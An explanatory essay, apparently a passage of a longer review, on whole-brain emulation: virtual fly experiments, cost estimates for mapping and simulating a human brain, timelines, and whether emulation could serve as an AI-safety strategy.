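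Minnick and colleagues also added a simple form of learning. While a virtual fly smelled an odor, they sent a reinforcement signal that weakened certain synapses leading out of the mushroom body. All 20 flies had approached the odor before training, and none reached it afterwards. However, flies that received the signal without the odor also learned to avoid the odor, so they had not learned to associate the odor with the signal. In a real fly, an odor activates 5–10% of the mushroom body's main cells, but in the model about two thirds of them were active even with no odor. The virtual flies learned properly only after the team cut the strength of one class of synapse to 15% of what the map implied. The team knew to do this from other researchers' recordings of living flies.

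None of these teams tried the harder test that Sandberg and Bostrom had proposed, which was to train an animal, scan it, and see whether the copy remembered the training.

### What it would cost to map a human brain

Going from a fly to a person is hard partly because nobody knows how to get all the measurements. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that researchers will probably never record a living human brain cell by cell, for physical and ethical reasons. The largest recordings cover about a million mouse neurons at once, too slowly to catch individual spikes. The number of neurons recorded has roughly doubled every five years since the 1950s. At that pace, going from a million to the brain's 86 billion would take about 80 years, even if physics allowed it. Optical methods have recently been improving faster, but they work only near the surface of a large brain.

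Zanichelli and colleagues therefore recommend first measuring everything in worms, fish and flies to learn the rules by which a neuron's structure and chemistry determine what it does. Researchers could then use those rules to interpret a scan of a dead human brain, a problem Sandberg and Bostrom described earlier. The plan depends on the rules carrying over from small animals to people.

The cost of the scan itself is easier to estimate. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain, so the Wellcome Trust's 2023 estimates for a mouse can be multiplied by that figure.

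| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $200–300 million | $480–720 billion |
| Proofreading, 2023 methods | $7–21 billion | $17–50 trillion |
| Proofreading at one eightieth of that cost | $90–260 million | $210–630 billion |
| Electron microscopes, running for a year | 100 | 240,000 |

The proofreading figures for humans may be about double what they should be, since a human brain has only about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain. The microscope figure is fairly close to an independent estimate in the 2025 report that 30,000 microscopes would take a decade.

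The third row reflects PATHFINDER, a Google program that learned what a plausible neuron looks like from thousands of correctly traced ones. It rejects many of the bad joins that people used to have to find, and Schons estimates that it reduces human work about 80-fold. To automate more of the checking, *Autoproof* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, 2025) trained a program on corrections that people had already made. On the male fly's map, the program could have delivered 90% of the value of one stage of proofreading for 20% of the cost. *ConnectomeBench2* (Brown, Farkas and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 716,000 expert decisions on data from mice, humans, zebrafish and flies. Its abstract reports that a model trained on these decisions matched human accuracy for several species.

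Januszewski and Rieger cut PATHFINDER's errors by 4.4% by training it partly on artificial neurons, and calculated that this would save 157 person-years of proofreading on a mouse brain. If proofreading time falls in proportion to errors, the remaining proofreading would still take about 3,400 person-years for a mouse brain and more than eight million for a human brain. They describe whole mammal brains as "far out of reach". Schons is more optimistic and thinks mapping a mouse brain could take about five years and cost $100 million.

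Schons is counting on two further techniques. In expansion microscopy, technicians soak brain tissue in a gel that swells, enlarging the tissue up to about twentyfold, so that synapses become visible under light microscopes, which are cheaper than electron microscopes. They can also stain particular proteins, which would supply some of the chemical information that electron microscopes don't capture. In the second, the nonprofit E11 Bio gives each neuron a random combination of proteins that works like a coloured barcode, so software can recognise distant fragments as parts of the same cell.

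A 2026 memo on LessWrong estimates that scanning a human brain would cost about $4 billion with expansion microscopy and roughly $100 billion with electron microscopes. The author worked out many of the numbers with Anthropic's Claude and calls them rough. The $4 billion estimate also assumes combining the best tissue preparation with microscopes 56 times faster than those used with it so far, which nobody has done. Schons extrapolates a cost of about $100 billion for a first human brain map.

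### Running a human emulation

Computing is less of an obstacle, as it was for the forecasters of the 1990s. For a moderately detailed model, the 2025 report's data allow 80,000 operations per second for each of 170 trillion synapses, and 3.45 million for each of 86 billion neurons. Together this comes to

1.7 × 10^14 × 80,000 + 8.6 × 10^10 × 3.45 × 10^6 ≈ 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s

An H100, a common AI chip, performs about 6.7 × 10^13 operations per second of the kind brain models use, so running the emulation in real time would take roughly 200,000 of them. AI companies already own that many, though the estimate leaves out long-term learning.

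The chips would also have to read data fast enough. If the program updates every synapse 10,000 times a second, it has to read about 2.7 × 10^19 bytes each second, which would take nine million H100s. But most neurons fire only a few times a second, and the program could update a synapse only when a spike reaches it. The memo estimates that the program would then need about 20,000 chips, mainly to hold a few petabytes of data in memory. That estimate assumes the program can also discard the weakest synapses, which nobody has shown to be harmless.

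In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics chips. It took about ten hours to simulate five minutes. They guessed the wiring from a scan of one researcher's brain, which was far too coarse to show single cells. They gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. Like Izhikevich's 2005 simulation, it was more a test of computers than a model of anybody's brain.

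Renting 20,000 H100s costs about $40,000 an hour. The human contract lawyer in Hanson's example earned $120,000 a year. Running an emulation of her on those GPUs at normal speed for 2,000 hours a year would cost $80 million. Computing would have to become more than 600 times cheaper before her emulated copies could compete with human lawyers, and by then they would also have to compete with AI.

Speed is also a problem. Hanson and Salamon both imagined emulations that think a thousand times faster than people. At that speed, a model that advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond would have to finish each step in 100 nanoseconds, the time light takes to travel 30 metres. Thousands of chips would have to exchange signals within that time. The memo puts the practical limit on current chips at about five times human speed. Chips designed for the purpose might do much better, but the first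 emulations would not reach a thousand times human speed.

### When an emulation might arrive

Schons expects an accurate model of a fly or a young fish in three to eight years, if someone spends around $100 million. If that works, he thinks a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He says the costs could easily be ten times higher and the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer, arriving as late as the end of the century. He expects the first human model to combine data from many people, so it would not emulate any particular person.

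The LessWrong memo expects AGI well before that, and treats emulation as something AGI might build. Software could take over the remaining proofreading, choose the most informative experiments, and fit the models to the results. AI might also help find the rules by which neurons change over hours and days, which the memo considers the most uncertain part. Researchers could measure these rules by growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them, and then killing them to read their chemistry. Nobody knows how many measurements it would take. A million would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion. A capable enough AI might replace some measurements with simulations of the molecules in a synapse, but these currently cost at least a thousand times more per measurement.

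Some of the work would take time even for a superintelligent AI. Neurons in a dish take one to three months to mature. Preparing a human brain for the microscope takes several weeks, and scanning it within a year would require about 16,000 microscopes. Scanning also destroys the brain, so a careful team would first test the whole process on mice, in case the scans miss something important. The memo concludes that emulation would take at least six months after AGI if everything worked the first time, and more realistically over a year, with about $10 billion of equipment.

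Schons doubts that AI will speed up emulation this much, because the work involves dozens of interdependent steps, many of them chemical, and people take years to learn the laboratory skills. This seems right for AI that assists researchers, but less so for AI that can do everything a good laboratory does and has billions of dollars to spend. If AGI arrived in 2032, the memo's reasoning would allow a human emulation by 2034, more than ten years before Schons's central date. But someone would still have to want an emulation when AI could already do the work emulations were supposed to do.

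Instead of emulations helping people build AI safely, AI would then help people build emulations, which is roughly what Yudkowsky expected around 2000.

### Emulation as a safety plan since 2022

Rapid progress in language models revived the hope of achieving brain emulation before artificial general intelligence. In 2023, besides the Foresight workshop, there was a discussion on LessWrong about whether a crash programme could upload AI-safety researchers by 2040. One sceptic calculated that a single upload would need 300,000 times the computing power of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, but later admitted getting the number of synapses wrong by a factor of ten. The sceptic also doubted that suitable people would volunteer for a scan that would kill them and might produce a damaged copy. Others replied that people climb deadly mountains and go to war, and that someone dying of cancer might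 have little to lose.

Another participant called simulating every neuron wasteful and suggested finding out what calculations the brain's circuits perform and running those directly. The sceptic answered that the more you simplify, the more the result is a brain-inspired AI rather than an upload. That is a serious problem for the plan, because the simplifications needed to make an emulation run fast and use less computing power would also make it untrustworthy.

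Eon makes the most prominent current case for brain emulation. Andregg argues that people could keep up with superintelligent AI by becoming uploads, which would be "aligned, with your values, memories, relationships, and moral intuitions". In the same announcement, he says emulation would also help discover the algorithms that evolution produced for intelligence. Critics of emulation research fear that discovering these algorithms could lead to brain-inspired AI before emulation is achieved.

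The Effective Altruism Forum post that calls emulation research net harmful develops this worry. Its author expects researchers to run out of measurements and fill the gaps with machine learning. The result might resemble a person for thirty seconds, then slowly diverge as it follows learning rules that no human has. It could be very capable without having human values. A secret project might keep its partial results from AI companies, but the author doubts that such a large project could stay secret for so long. The post also mentions Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding. One neuroscientist there has described collecting brain data to discover the brain's "core algorithm".

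The memo considers early spending on emulation mostly useless rather than harmful. It estimates that neuroscience contributes about 3% of AI's progress and that $100 million would be about 7% of a year's relevant neuroscience spending, so investing that much would bring AI forward by less than a day. The same investment would bring emulation forward by only perhaps a third of a month, because AI would soon redo most of the work. The memo also questions whether an upload would be trustworthy. Antidepressants, sedatives and lack of sleep all change how people feel, learn or remember, so an emulation with slightly wrong rules for its synapses might behave like someone permanently drugged.

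The memo sees one situation where getting emulations sooner might help, which is a worldwide halt to AI development that later breaks down. Suppose the halt has a chance h of collapsing each month, and emulations will be ready after T months. Having them Δ months earlier makes a difference only if the halt would have collapsed during the months saved. The chance of that is about

h × Δ × e^(−hT)

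For a given T, this is highest when h is 1/T. With T at 12 months and Δ at 0.3, the maximum is 0.9%, and the memo uses 0.3% as a more typical value. It then assumes a 1% chance that the world agrees to such a halt and that emulations would be useful during it, and that emulations arriving in time would cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. On these guesses, $100 million lowers the risk by about three in a million.

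Someone who thinks a long halt is likely, or that emulation is closer than it looks, would get a much larger number. But a bigger project does not easily answer the memo, because the danger described in the forum post grows as the project progresses. A $100 million project would probably change little either way. A project with tens of billions of dollars might get far enough to matter, but it would produce years of partial results about how brains learn before it emulated a person.

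Schons began studying emulation hoping it would make AI safer, but says the speed of AI development has made him less certain of that. He now puts more weight on what emulations could do for medicine and neuroscience, where it matters much less whether they arrive before AGI.
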